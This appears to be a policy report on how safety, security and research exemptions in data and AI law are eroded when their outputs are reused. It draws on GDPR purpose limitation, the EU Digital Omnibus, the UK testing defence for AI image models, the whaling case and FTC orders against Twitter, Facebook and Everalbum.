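# Safety, security and research exemptions in AI rules, and how reuse erodes them

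## What a purpose-based exemption is and how reuse can undo it

A purpose-based exemption frees an activity from a rule because of why it is done. Lawyers also call this a carve-out. Some copyright statutes let researchers copy works that a business would have to license, and some laws against tampering with software exempt people who look for flaws to get them fixed. In rules on AI and data, the usual reasons are safety, security and scientific research.

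An exempt activity produces outputs such as data, labels, trained models, tools, findings, and information that one organisation passes to another. These outlast the activity, and whoever holds them can use them for purposes the lawmakers did not have in mind. An exemption erodes when it comes to cover activities that its stated purpose does not justify.

### Why lawmakers exempt by purpose

Rules on data and software mostly forbid acts, and the same act can protect people or harm them. A thief and a security auditor may break the same software lock in the same way. A firm that copies a million photographs of faces may be building a tool to find missing children or to follow strangers. A rule that bans the breaking or copying whatever its purpose forbids the protective uses along with the harmful ones.

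British law on child sexual abuse images shows how a flat ban can prevent safety testing. Creating or possessing such an image is a crime even when an AI model generates it, so developers could not check whether their own models would produce one. Authorities could remove images only after offenders had made and shared them, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks this material, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated images in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Ministers therefore asked Parliament for the power to authorise particular developers and charities to test models.

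The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets. It lets ministers make regulations allowing organisations to possess image-generating models for what the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) calls "an appropriate purpose", such as safety testing. A tester and an offender use the model in the same way, so the law has to distinguish them by their purpose and by who they are.

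### The elements of an exemption

Suppose a statute forbids copying recordings of a person's voice without that person's permission, and its drafters want to exempt medical researchers who study how illness changes speech. The drafters have to settle six things. The sentences below are invented.

| Element | Sentence of statute |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | "This section applies to universities, hospitals and any body that the Minister authorises." |
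| Which acts it covers | "A body to which this section applies may copy and store voice recordings without the speaker's permission." |
| Purpose condition | "The body must make the copy for the purpose of scientific research into disease." |
| Output condition | "No person may use the copy, or a model trained on it, to decide whether to employ or insure anyone." |
| Who must prove the purpose | "A body that relies on this section must prove the purpose for which it made the copy." |
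| When it ends | "This section expires on 31 December 2031 unless Parliament renews it." |

Statutes mix these elements. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, and lists defences. One is open to anybody who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Two others are restricted, one to the intelligence services and one to people working for or assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator. It is easy to check whether someone belongs to a restricted group because membership is a matter of record, so a defence open to anybody depends much more on its purpose condition.

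The testing power covers a fairly narrow set of acts. The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, written to justify the power, limits it to investigating whether a technology was built to create prohibited material or could help someone create it.

Small differences in the wording of a purpose condition matter a lot. The crime prevention defence in the 2026 Act requires only that the person acted "for the purposes of" that work, which allows for a second motive. The exemption for internet providers is stricter. They may store a user's data temporarily if the storage is "solely for the purpose of" carrying the transmission. Under this sole-purpose test, any additional purpose defeats the exemption.

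If drafters leave out the output condition, the exemption governs only the copying. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) contains an early attempt to write an output condition for AI, in a private licence rather than a statute. It proposed a menu of permissions for datasets. Under the "research" option, a user may train a model but may reuse it only for research and may not give outsiders access to it. A re-entry clause also limits reuse, by bringing an exempt thing back under the ordinary rules once somebody uses it for another purpose.

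Whether an exemption applies often depends in practice on what can be proved, because the person who acted knows the purpose and the other side has to guess at it. The defences in the 2026 Act put the burden of proof on the accused. American courts can reach the same result from the layout of a statute. According to Oyez, an archive of US Supreme Court cases, the Court held unanimously in *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a 2025 pension case, that when Congress sets exemptions apart from the prohibition, whoever invokes one must plead and prove it.

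An exemption can end for everyone on a set date, through a sunset clause, or for one user at a time. The Home Office chose the second method for its testers. Regulations may allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and may make breaching its conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Neither method recovers a model that has already left the exempt user's control.

### Why outputs are the weak point

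Whether an activity meets the purpose condition normally depends on its purpose when it starts. If a hospital copies voice recordings for research in March, a later change of plan doesn't make that copying unlawful. By November the hospital may have a trained model. Copying the model costs almost nothing, other developers can combine it with theirs, and the people who end up with it never relied on the exemption and may not know there was one.

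The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier focus much of their work on this gap. Their standard example is a model that detects depression from speech, which medical researchers train on recordings from volunteer psychiatric patients. The patients consent because they want better diagnosis. But insurers could later use the finished model or the anonymised training data to score customers, and employers could use them to screen job applicants. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue that EU law does too little to stop this. (Purpose limitation is the data-protection principle that nobody may use data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one.) According to heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two, a company already sells software to personnel departments that is supposed to recognise depressed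 applicants by voice. This is evidence of a market for such software, but it doesn't show that a clinical model has been reused there.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often licences, the private terms under which people publish datasets and models, are kept through reuse. They traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, through a model trained on it to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the chains that began with a permissive licence, which imposes few conditions, 95.1 per cent still had one at the end. The figure was below 7 per cent for every category of licence that imposed real obligations. The closest thing in the data to a purpose condition is a family of machine-learning licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. StarCoder,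 a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and declare a recognisable licence had dropped those terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the same site, reports a roughly similar pattern. As developers build one model from another, the licences shift from commercial and restrictive terms towards permissive ones. They also shift towards copyleft, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms, so some obligations do apply to downstream models.

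Neither study measures statutory exemptions, and a statutory duty binds people whether or not anyone copies it onto a label. Jewitt and colleagues could also trace only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on the site. Their figures still show how rarely the person at the end of a chain would learn of a limit set at the beginning. They also show the scale of ordinary reuse. One image collection, ImageNet-1K, was used to train 243 models, which were then used in 1,709 applications.

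### Three routes of erosion

An output can move to a new use. For example, the hospital's depression model ends up in a recruiter's screening software after changing hands twice. This can happen without anyone lying. The hospital did research, the buyer bought a model, and the exemption included nothing about what either of them did next.

The legislature or a regulator can also widen the permitted purposes. A parliament that allowed the copying of voice recordings for research into disease might add the words "or the detection of benefit fraud" five years later. This happens in the open and may be sensible, but extending an exemption for data that somebody already holds takes much less argument than creating one. The British testing defence includes a similar mechanism. Ministers may amend the list of offences it covers, and the Home Office memorandum concedes that this "could be to expand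 the scope" of the defence. The memorandum gives a routine and plausible reason, which is to keep the list current as the criminal law changes in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Parliament must approve each amendment, but it has no vote on who becomes an authorised tester.

The stated purpose can also be false from the start, as when a company labels product development "research" to escape the rules for products, then launches when it is ready. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) work out how firms might do this under the EU AI Act, which exempts systems made solely for scientific research. They also describe a variant in which a firm moves work into its research arm knowing that some of the results will probably "leak" into products, and deliberately avoids checking whether they do. This falls somewhere between a false label and honest research that is later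 reused in a product. As of June 2025, they had found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new, so they argued from precedents. These include whaling and American patent law, where several defendants claimed an experimental-use exemption for activities that made them money, and lost.

### Telling reuse from erosion

In the whaling case, a court had to decide when activity under a research exemption stops counting as research. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan dropped its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1986 and began a research programme under such permits the following season. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Its successor, launched in 2005, had no end date and set a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.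 Meat from the whales killed under the permits was sold.

Australia sued Japan over its whaling programme, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) the International Court of Justice asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable given Japan's stated research aims. It declined to define science or to ask what Japanese officials privately wanted. The judges looked at how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, compared the planned catch with the actual one, and considered what science the programme had produced. They found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could do part of the work. The permits failed the test and Japan had to revoke them, as the environmental-law network ELAW records in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*.

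The convention permits the sale of the meat, and the court held that a government does not lose the exemption merely by selling meat to fund research. But a government may not kill more whales than the research needs to make money from the meat. In the court's words, the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme".

The same reasoning largely applies to data. A hospital that finishes its study and then licenses the model to a maker of diagnostic software has reused an output, probably to everyone's benefit. If it collects ten times the recordings its study needs because a buyer is waiting for the model, the exemption is covering data collection for a commercial product, not just for research. Reuse is often lawful. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists the ways European data protection law allows it, including consent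 and a new purpose close enough to the old one.

The whaling test works less well when the exempt party behaved properly and someone else reused the output. In that case, one can ask whether the later user could lawfully have made the output directly. If a recruiter could not have copied psychiatric patients' recordings, a recruiter who obtains the model trained on them benefits from an exemption written for researchers. But this check also flags acceptable reuse. A drug company could not have copied the recordings either, yet nobody would object to its reading the published finding that depression slows speech, since the research was meant to spread findings. A trained model is a harder case than a published finding, because people can use it to do to new people what the researchers did to volunteers.

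An older term, "function creep", covers part of this. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a continuation of the last, but together the steps change the kind of thing the system does. Koops also observes that the term is pejorative and that people use it to demand a debate. "Erosion" is also somewhat pejorative, which is a reason to want evidence before using it.

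Anyone who wants to know whether a particular exemption has eroded therefore needs to find out four things:

- what the law exempted, for whom and on what purpose condition;
- what limited the outputs, if anything did;
- what happened to those outputs afterwards;
- what the evidence shows, and of what kind it is.

The last of these needs the most care. A court's finding about a named programme is much stronger evidence than a count of missing licence labels, and a scholar's account of what firms could do is weaker than either. If no abuse of an exemption is known, there may have been none, or nobody may have been in a position to look for it.

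## European data protection: purpose limitation and its research exception

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Its principle of purpose limitation restricts the reuse of data, but scientific research has an exemption. A hospital that collected records to treat patients can therefore usually study them later. The exemption does much less to control later reuse of the research data for other purposes.

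### From the 1970s to the GDPR

An American government committee set out an early version of purpose limitation in 1973, in a list of fair-information principles for computerised records. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that the list required a way for people to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the fuller argument ten years later. The Act for West Germany's census, planned for spring 1983, let town halls use the returns to correct their population registers. In December 1983 the court struck down that part of the Act. The judges reasoned that computers can link any record to any other, so no item of data is trivial in itself, and its importance depends on how it can be used. They also reasoned that people can't decide freely how to behave if they can't tell what others know about them or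 how that information will be used. The legislature therefore has to define precisely the purpose for which data is collected, and officials have to use it only for that purpose.

The judges treated statistics differently. Nobody can list every use of a census in advance, because much of its value lies in answering questions that arise later. So the court accepted a census without a narrow purpose, an exemption with what this report calls an output condition. The state had to keep the returns apart from ordinary administration and anonymise them early, and officials who took decisions about a household were not to see its answers.

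The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to include purpose limitation in its law. It allowed later use of data for "historical, statistical or scientific purposes" if the state provided safeguards. According to one of its recitals (the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law), those safeguards had above all to rule out using the data to support decisions about any particular individual.

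Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR has the same structure. Organisations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Research is still exempt, but the warning about decisions on individuals, which covered both science and statistics in 1995, now appears only in the recital on statistics.

### The compatibility test

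A new purpose is lawful if it is compatible with the old one. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) makes the first judgement about compatibility. It can skip this test if the people concerned consent to the new purpose or if a statute provides for it. Otherwise it must weigh at least five factors.

After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a separate database for testing. It had collected those details to supply subscriptions, so testing was a new purpose. The EU's Court of Justice considered the case in 2022.

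| Factor in Article 6(4) | Digi's test database |
|---|---|
| Any link between the old and new purposes | Digi needed correct records to supply the service its customers had bought, so the link was close. |
| The context of collection, including the relationship between the people and the controller | Subscribers could expect their telecoms company to repair its own records. |
| The nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive | Nothing before the court suggested that the data were sensitive, as health data would be. |
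| The possible consequences for the people concerned | Nothing before the court suggested that the testing itself harmed subscribers. |
| Safeguards, such as encryption | Nothing before the court suggested that these were missing, but the Hungarian court had to check. |

On these facts, the testing looked compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, so the reuse was probably lawful. Digi then failed to delete the copy, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company. The Court of Justice held that keeping the database after the tests broke a separate principle, storage limitation, which forbids holding data for longer than its purpose requires.

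Suppose instead that Digi had sold the copy to a lender that wanted to know who pays phone bills late. The sale would almost certainly fail the test, because its link to supplying a phone service would be weak, customers would not expect it, and some could be refused loans as a result.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the principle "rather toothless" in practice. Controllers assess their own new purposes, using criteria that the two find insubstantial, and no assessment is needed when people consent. Digi's case partly supports their view, because the regulator learned of the database only after a hacker had found it. The test also depends on how narrowly the controller described its original purpose. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators until 2018, warned that phrases such as "IT-security purposes"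 and "future research" are usually too vague to count as specific.

### What the research exemption allows

Article 5(1)(b) presumes that further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest is compatible with the original purpose. If a university had asked Digi for customer records to study how often people move house, it could have relied on that presumption instead of the five factors. However, the Working Party wrote that similar wording in the 1995 Directive gave no general authorisation to reuse data for research. Sensitive data such as medical records also need an additional legal ground.

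Researchers may also keep data for longer than the original purpose required, and may refuse a deletion request that would seriously damage the research. National law may limit people's rights to see their data, correct them or object to their use. Patients can consent to an area of research, not only to a single named project.

In exchange, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need. They should replace names with codes, which is called pseudonymisation, if the research can still succeed that way. They must use data that no longer identify anyone if such data are enough for the work.

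These safeguards cover the data researchers hold and don't limit what anyone does with a finding or a model. The duty to remove identities even works against purpose limitation, because the GDPR covers only personal data. A research group that anonymises its recordings has done what Article 89 requires, and the principle no longer restricts how anyone uses or shares those recordings.

When processing serves research and another purpose at the same time, Article 89 allows limits on people's rights only for the research. This is less strict than a sole-purpose test. But the rule covers only simultaneous purposes, so it doesn't help when a second purpose is added two years later.

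The scope of the exemption depends on what counts as research, which the binding articles of the GDPR do not define. Under Recital 159, the term should be read "in a broad manner" that includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research, so a company's product laboratory can plausibly qualify.

Recital 162, on statistics, is much stricter about outputs than recital 159, on research. Statistical work has to produce aggregate results, and neither the results nor the underlying data may support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". For example, a bank that studies late payments by postcode under the statistics exemption should not use the result to decide on a particular customer's loan. If its laboratory describes the same study as research into credit risk, recital 159 contains no such restriction.

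A narrow clause in Recital 159 brings some uses of research results back under the GDPR's general rules. If health research gives a reason to act in a participant's interest, for instance because a scan shows a tumour, those rules apply to whatever the doctors do next. The clause doesn't mention action against a participant's interests, or any action that affects people who took no part in the research.

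### Functional separation

The Working Party's 2013 opinion proposed functional separation as a way to close part of this gap. Under this approach, researchers may use personal data to learn about groups, but nobody may use those data to take measures or make decisions about the individuals concerned unless those individuals have specifically agreed. The regulators applied this to both research and statistics, including commercial statistics such as market research.

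The opinion distinguished large-scale data analysis that looks for general patterns from analysis used to make decisions about individuals. A supermarket can study its loyalty-card records without consent to find out which goods people buy together, if it keeps the analysis separate from its dealings with individual customers. For example, it could code the records, hold the key elsewhere and bar the analysts from identifying anybody. The regulators thought that the supermarket would almost always need a customer's opt-in consent to predict what she will buy and adjust her offers.

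Functional separation is an output condition, and an organisation can check its own compliance by looking at who can access which database. But it came from an advisory body's interpretation of the old Directive, and EU lawmakers put it in the GDPR's recital on statistics and left it out of the one on research.

Functional separation also protects only the people in the dataset. If a recruiter runs Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's depression model on job applicants, the recruiter makes no decision about the patients whose recordings trained it. The hospital could comply fully with functional separation without protecting the applicants, whose voices it never recorded.

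### Where the principle stops

Purpose limitation does not apply to anonymised data, because the GDPR covers only personal data. An insurer can therefore obtain an anonymised research dataset and train its own model on it without asking whether insurance is compatible with medical research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers and shared anonymised data with insurance companies. UK Biobank defended the access as health research in the public interest. The case shows that insurers can get research data, but not that any of them used the data to price a policy.

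Pseudonymised data can also fall outside data protection law. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people concerned, even though they remain personal data for whoever holds the key to their identities.

Trained models are the disputed case. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier divide a model's life into three stages. In the first, the developer trains the model on personal data, and purpose limitation applies. In the second, the developer stores the finished model as numerical weights, which may contain no personal data if good anonymisation techniques were used. In the third, somebody applies the model to a person, and the resulting score is personal data again. By then the purpose attached to the training data no longer applies, and the score usually concerns somebody whose data was not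 used in training.

The argument from the second stage depends on the weights being anonymous. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, was more cautious in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It said regulators should decide case by case. Under its test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or that a user could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Regulators should assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

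A model that returns only a depression score might well count as anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to it until somebody used it on a new person. If an attacker could recover a patient's recording from the model, for instance, the GDPR would still apply, and the hospital would need a legal basis to pass the model on. Better protection of patients' identities therefore allows the model to circulate more freely.

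The Board also considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not in itself make later use unlawful. Some regulators have ordered companies to delete models. The Board's opinion helps to decide whether the GDPR covers a model, but it expressly leaves out the compatibility of purposes, so it gives no guidance on when a lawfully trained research model may be used for a new purpose.

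### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to restrict the model itself. In their main scenario, the hospital sells its depression model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline. Scoring a caller falls under the GDPR, and the insurer would ask for consent, but this consent means little because a caller who refuses may not get a policy. The insurer might also build the model into a larger one that outputs only a price. The prediction of depression would then influence the price without appearing in any record. Consent is similarly weak in their briefer example of job screening, where an applicant who refuses voice analysis loses the chance of the job.

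Their proposal has two rules. Under the first, nobody may train, use or transfer a model for purposes other than those for which its training data were collected. The organisation that trains the model has to state its purpose, such as "medical care", by the time training starts, and that purpose has to match the one given when the data were collected. Everyone who later receives a copy must keep to the same purpose, including a buyer who never dealt with a patient.

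The second rule would cover datasets, including anonymous ones. Anyone who wants to train a model would have to prove why the data were originally collected and keep to that purpose. The two call this "backward accountability". They also want developers to register with a supervisory authority any model that others could put to a high-risk secondary use, however harmless its first purpose. For research, they propose adding a condition on outputs to Article 89, which currently has none. Models and anonymised datasets derived from research data would have to stay in research.

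One argument for the proposal is that it protects trust. Patients may stop volunteering recordings for psychiatry if insurers end up with the results, so a limit on reuse could help research as well as restrict it. The other argument is that whoever holds the model has the power to estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record. The two authors think the law should control this power before anyone uses it. Individual rights come too late, since applicants seldom know that a model has scored them.

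The proposal leaves unclear how strictly it would limit reuse. Its first rule lets the model serve only the original purposes, but elsewhere Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let reusers of training data pursue "compatible purposes". Allowing compatible purposes would bring back the weaknesses they find in Article 6(4), unless a regulator assessed compatibility. Limiting reuse to the original purposes could make useful work unlawful. For example, whether a charity could use the depression model for a crisis line would depend on whether the hospital had stated the model's purpose as "medical care" or "diagnosis of psychiatric patients".

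General-purpose models are even harder, because a large language model learns from billions of pages written for countless reasons, and no developer could prove the purpose of each. A strict reading of the second rule would stop such training, while a looser reading that accepted "generating text" as the purpose would exclude almost nothing. The French regulator, CNIL, takes a middle course under existing law and accepts a purpose that names the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities. This tells people what a developer is building, but it would not prevent a recruiter from using the model. A recruiter might also ask a general-purpose model to judge an applicant's mood from an interview, so restricting the hospital's model would block only one way of doing this.

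Enforcement is the other difficulty, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves describe serious failures to enforce the GDPR as it stands. Backward accountability would spare a regulator from tracing a model through five owners, because the current user would have to produce the history. But most users couldn't produce one today, since few models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Honest developers would lose access to many models until record-keeping improved, and a dishonest one could still hide a model inside a larger product.

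The Data Protection Board's opinion contains a weaker duty of the same kind. A company that deploys somebody else's model should check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully, at least where the model still contains personal data. A recruiter's check on the depression model would achieve nothing, because the hospital had its patients' consent and broke no rule.

### How the definition of research is changing

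While these two scholars want tighter control of what leaves research, lawmakers in Britain and the EU have concentrated on what counts as research. Britain has already changed its definition through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law in June 2025, and its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. It defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, and whether commercial or not.

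Much of this repeats recital 159, but it is now in the binding text. During the bill's passage, the House of Lords voted to require that the research also be in the public interest. Peers feared that AI companies would describe ordinary product development as science to reuse personal data. Ministers replied that the word "reasonably" already excludes false labels, and that scientists doing basic research often can't show a public benefit in advance. The government removed the public-interest requirement in the House of Commons.

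British law is stricter than the GDPR about using research data to make decisions about individuals. Since 2018 it has withheld the research exemption from processing done to take measures or decisions about a particular person in the data, except in approved medical research. The 2025 Act keeps that rule. Britain therefore combines a wide definition of research with a binding form of functional separation, although this too protects only the people whose data the researchers hold.

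The EU's Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several digital laws at once, would define scientific research. The European Commission published it in November 2025, and it is still a proposal. Its research provisions aim to reduce barriers to innovation, according to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) gives the proposed definition in full. The definition covers research that supports innovation, including technological development and demonstration. The research may add to scientific knowledge or just "apply existing knowledge in novel ways". It must aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow ethical standards, and it may also serve a commercial interest.

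The Commission would also amend Article 5(1)(b) so that research is compatible with the original purpose "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". That would settle any doubt about whether researchers must apply the five factors. Together, the two changes would help a company that wants to develop a product from data it already holds. If the project met the definition, the company would not have to show that the project was compatible with its original reason for collecting the data. It would still need the Article 89 safeguards and a legal ground for the processing.

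The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first dropped the definition. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Several governments then asked for a common definition after all, and the Council's presidency proposed a "principle-based" one.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) contains a narrower draft than the Commission's. It requires researchers to work autonomously and independently, follow a systematic method that meets the standards of their field, and produce "verifiable and transparent results". A company that builds a product in secret would find this hard to satisfy, although a recital allows for trade secrets. The controller must assess case by case whether its work is research, and substantiate any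 claim that it is.

The draft is less strict about outputs. The definition no longer includes the sentence on commercial interests, but a recital still allows companies to conduct research and adds that its outcome "may be applied for public interest, private or commercial purposes". Under the same recital, researchers should protect people from harm "due to their participation", but a job applicant assessed by the finished model has not participated in the research.

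Supporters of a definition mostly want certainty. Wyber, who writes for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, accepts that the worry about weaker protection is legitimate. But he argues that without a definition, regulators and courts decide case by case, and researchers can't know in advance whether their work qualifies. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, supports a definition based on methods in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (27 November 2026). It welcomes the Council's progress and asks for changes so that basic research and attempts to reproduce earlier results clearly qualify, whatever their practical use.

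Critics think the Commission's wording extends a privilege to ordinary business. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes it as an attempt to expand the definition of research. The criticism is fair with respect to the binding text, but recital 159 of the GDPR already names technological development and privately funded research, so some of the expansion dates from the regulation's adoption in 2016. The newer risk comes from the reference to applying existing knowledge, which describes much of product engineering.

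Members of the European Parliament disagree about the same points. Wyber reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition largely unchanged in their joint draft of June 2026, then proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other members want the text to confirm that training and testing AI systems can be research, while members on the far left and far right want these activities excluded. Wyber objects that excluding them would conflict with the Commission's own campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe.

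The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), although the German objections he reports concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament was due to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two can negotiate a final text. That date now looks doubtful. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. Until a bill passes, the GDPR has no binding definition of research, and recital 159 remains the main guide.

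Rudl reports that the Council's position would also confirm that a company may train AI on personal data in its own "legitimate interest", with a right for people to object. Some developers would then have less need to call their work research. But a legitimate interest is only a legal ground for processing and doesn't make a new purpose compatible with an old one, so companies that want to reuse data they already have would still have a reason to call their work research.

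Another clause in the June draft of the Council of the EU does set an output condition for sensitive data (such as health details) that end up in an AI system by accident. The developer must remove the data. If that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer must prevent anyone from using them for other purposes or to produce outputs, and must not make them available to third parties. The draft contains no comparable limit on a model that researchers deliberately train on health data.

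## Security data reused for advertising and policing

Twitter collected phone numbers to protect its users' accounts and also used them to target advertising, without saying so when it asked for them. The EU collected asylum seekers' fingerprints to work out which country should handle each claim, and later changed that purpose openly by passing a law that let the police search them. Neither case involves a research exemption like the GDPR's, but in both, a stated purpose justified collecting data that turned out to be useful for something else.

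### Twitter's security numbers

US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, relies mostly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can largely choose its own purposes for using data, but it may not mislead people about them.

Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter asked users for contact details for three security reasons, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed on the FTC's behalf. About two million people gave a phone number for two-factor authentication, which requires a texted code as well as a password. About 37 million gave a number or an email address to help them recover a lost account. About 104 million gave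 contact details because Twitter had noticed suspicious activity and told them to prove who they were. Twitter could withhold full access until they did.

Advertisers could upload their own customers' contact details or import lists from data brokers. Twitter matched these lists against the details its users had supplied, so advertisers could target people who appeared in both. It began matching email addresses in January 2014 and added phone numbers that September. A user who gave Twitter her phone number to secure her account also made it easier for advertisers who already had the number to target her.

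Twitter revealed the practice in October 2019 and described it as inadvertent. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2022, called the security purpose a "pretext". The FTC did not need to decide whether Twitter meant to deceive users, because a statement can be deceptive without that intent. The security features worked, so what Twitter told users was true but incomplete. The case ended in a settlement, and no court tested the allegations.

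Twitter's general privacy policy did say that it used phone numbers and email addresses for advertising, but the FTC did not consider this enough, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022). The agency held that a specific promise made when people hand over information counts for more than broad wording in a long document. A company therefore can't ask for data for one purpose and disclose others only in its privacy policy.

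Twitter had also joined the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring Europeans' data to the US. Members promised to follow the European principle of purpose limitation, which meant not processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection. The complaint treated Twitter's failure to keep this promise as another deception.

### What Twitter and Facebook had to do

Twitter paid a $150 million penalty, which the government could seek because a 2011 FTC order already prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' contact details. Twitter earned $2.99 billion from advertising in 2019 alone, though only part of that can have come from matched lists.

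The order also regulates Twitter's conduct. The FTC's announcement and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* describe the main duties:

- Twitter may not profit from the data it collected deceptively.
- It must offer ways of securing an account that don't require a phone number.
- It had to notify US users who joined before 17 September 2019.
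- It must write a privacy review before it launches any product that collects users' private information.
- An independent assessor must examine its privacy programme regularly.

The ban on profiting is an output condition imposed after the reuse. Twitter can still text login codes to the numbers but cannot make money from them.

Facebook had accepted a similar term in 2019, as a small part of a $5 billion settlement that was mostly about other privacy failures. It had asked users for their phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used them for advertising. The settlement bars Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it obtained them for security features (FTC, 2019).

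The binding text, in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), is narrower. It covers only numbers that users gave before the order took effect and that Facebook "has identified through its source tagging system" as given for security. Source tagging labels each number with the reason the user gave it. A limit on reuse is very hard to enforce without such labels, because a phone number looks the same whatever the reason for collecting it. For numbers given later, users depend on the order's general ban on misrepresentation, which Facebook could probably satisfy by telling them about the advertising.

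### Orders to delete models

A company that trains a model on wrongly obtained photographs keeps most of the benefit even if it later deletes the photographs. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete the models as well. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their profits. The FTC first used it in 2019, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a critical legal study.

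Everalbum is the clearest case of reuse. Its app, Ever, stored people's photographs. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company extracted millions of faces from those photographs and combined them with faces from public datasets to develop face recognition. According to the FTC, the company used some of that technology in a service for business customers but did not share the photographs with them.

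The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The words "in part" matter because Everalbum had combined its users' photographs with public images. Without those words, it could have argued that a model trained on both was not a product of its users' photographs.

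A year later the FTC used the remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The FTC announced that the companies had to pay $1.5 million and destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had identified any such algorithm. The order shows that the FTC was willing to demand deletion, but it isn't evidence that the companies deleted a model.

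From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, with tens of thousands of images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

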